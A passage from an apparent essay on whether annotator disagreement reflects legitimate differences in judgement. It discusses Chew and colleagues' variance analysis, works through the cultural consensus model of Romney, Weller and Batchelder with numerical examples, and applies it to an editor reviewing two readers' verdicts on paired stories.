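Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better. Their own criterion supports this only partly at best, because the item variance is almost four times the labeller and pair variances combined. They also count the judge variance, the largest of all, as a sign of individuality. But it measures how readily someone accepts labels in general, and two people can share a standard while applying it more or less strictly. For a typical item, a judge of average strictness would accept about 90 per cent of labels, and a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76 per cent.

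The pair term is the most interesting of the four but the least well supported, because there were only four annotators and the 16 pairs include each annotator judging their own labels. If people accept their own work more readily than other people's, that alone would produce some pair variance.

Another result supports Chew and colleagues better. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. When they counted only labels that the annotators later rejected, ambiguous items had lower odds than the others (a ratio of 0.68, interval 0.50 to 0.92). Annotators departed from the majority on these items and later stood by their labels. The first result is partly circular because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the labels themselves, but the second is harder to explain that way. They describe the diagnostic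 as evidence for legitimate variation, not proof, because two people may also agree through a shared shortcut or the same training.

Anthropologists have an older test. A researcher who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious wants to know the local answer, and has no key to mark them by. Romney, Weller and Batchelder showed in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) how to recover both the key and each person's knowledge of it from the pattern of matches. They assume that there is one key, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally hard. Person i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. Two people then match with probability

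mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L.

With two options, as in a choice between two stories, this rearranges to 2mᵢⱼ − 1 = DᵢDⱼ. Suppose the corrected match, 2mᵢⱼ − 1, is 0.72 for the first and second readers, 0.45 for the first and third, and 0.40 for the second and third. These three values are enough to calculate each reader's competence without knowing which stories were better. The first reader's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, or 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for the second reader and 0.5 for the third.

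If there is one answer key, a single set of competences will reproduce the table of corrected matches. Researchers check this with eigenvalues, which measure how much of the table each independent pattern accounts for. By custom, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and nobody's competence should be negative.

Suppose two readers care about plot and two care about prose, and readers in the same camp have a corrected match of 0.6. If the camps match each other only by chance, the two largest eigenvalues are both 1.2, and the table fails the test for a single answer key. But if readers from different camps have a corrected match of 0.3, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.6. Their ratio is exactly three, so the table just passes despite the two camps. A pass therefore means that one shared standard outweighs any others, which may still be present. The shared standard also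 need not be a good one, since a village can agree on a mistaken theory of contagion.

The editor can't run this test on Ruth and Omar alone, because two readers give only one match rate, which isn't enough to determine each reader's competence. She needs a larger panel, and she should use the verdicts its members gave before seeing one another's reasons, since the model assumes independent judgements. She should also include all 100 pairs, because Ruth and Omar disagree every time on the 15 disputed ones, and using only those would predetermine the result.

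### The fifteen that remain

This is the editor's record of the 40 disagreements:

| What she found | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| A judge wavered on repetition | 12 |
| The judges had understood the instructions differently | 5 |
| A verdict rested on a misreading | 8 |
| None of these | 15 |

The 15 may be legitimate differences because Ruth and Omar each hold a steady view, understand the task the same way, and give reasons that are true as far as anyone can check. But the editor found them by elimination, so they also include any failure that her steps didn't catch. About two are probably coin-tosses that came out the same way four times. In others, both judges may have overlooked something, or neither could explain what really led to the verdict.

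Omar's rule about point of view could easily have caused some of them. He says every time that the narrator changes halfway through, which is true, and Ruth's reasons don't move him because he thinks the rule matters more. To catch this, the editor has to test the rule itself, much as Hume proposed to correct a bad critic with examples the critic already enjoys. If one of Omar's favourite novels changes narrator in every chapter, he has to give up the rule, qualify it or think less of the novel. If he qualifies it and then reverses some of his verdicts, the original verdicts were wrong by his own standard.

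The editor may also have removed too many differences. Some of the 12 may have been weak preferences, and the 5 would return if she asked Ruth and Omar for their personal taste instead of the magazine's interest. The number of legitimate differences could therefore be higher or lower than 15.

The editor can get stronger evidence by testing a prediction. If Omar says he chose a story for its prose, the editor can give him and Ruth new pairs in which other readers have judged one story to be better written but weaker in plot. Omar should choose the better-written story far more often than Ruth does. If he doesn't, he hasn't been using the standard he named.
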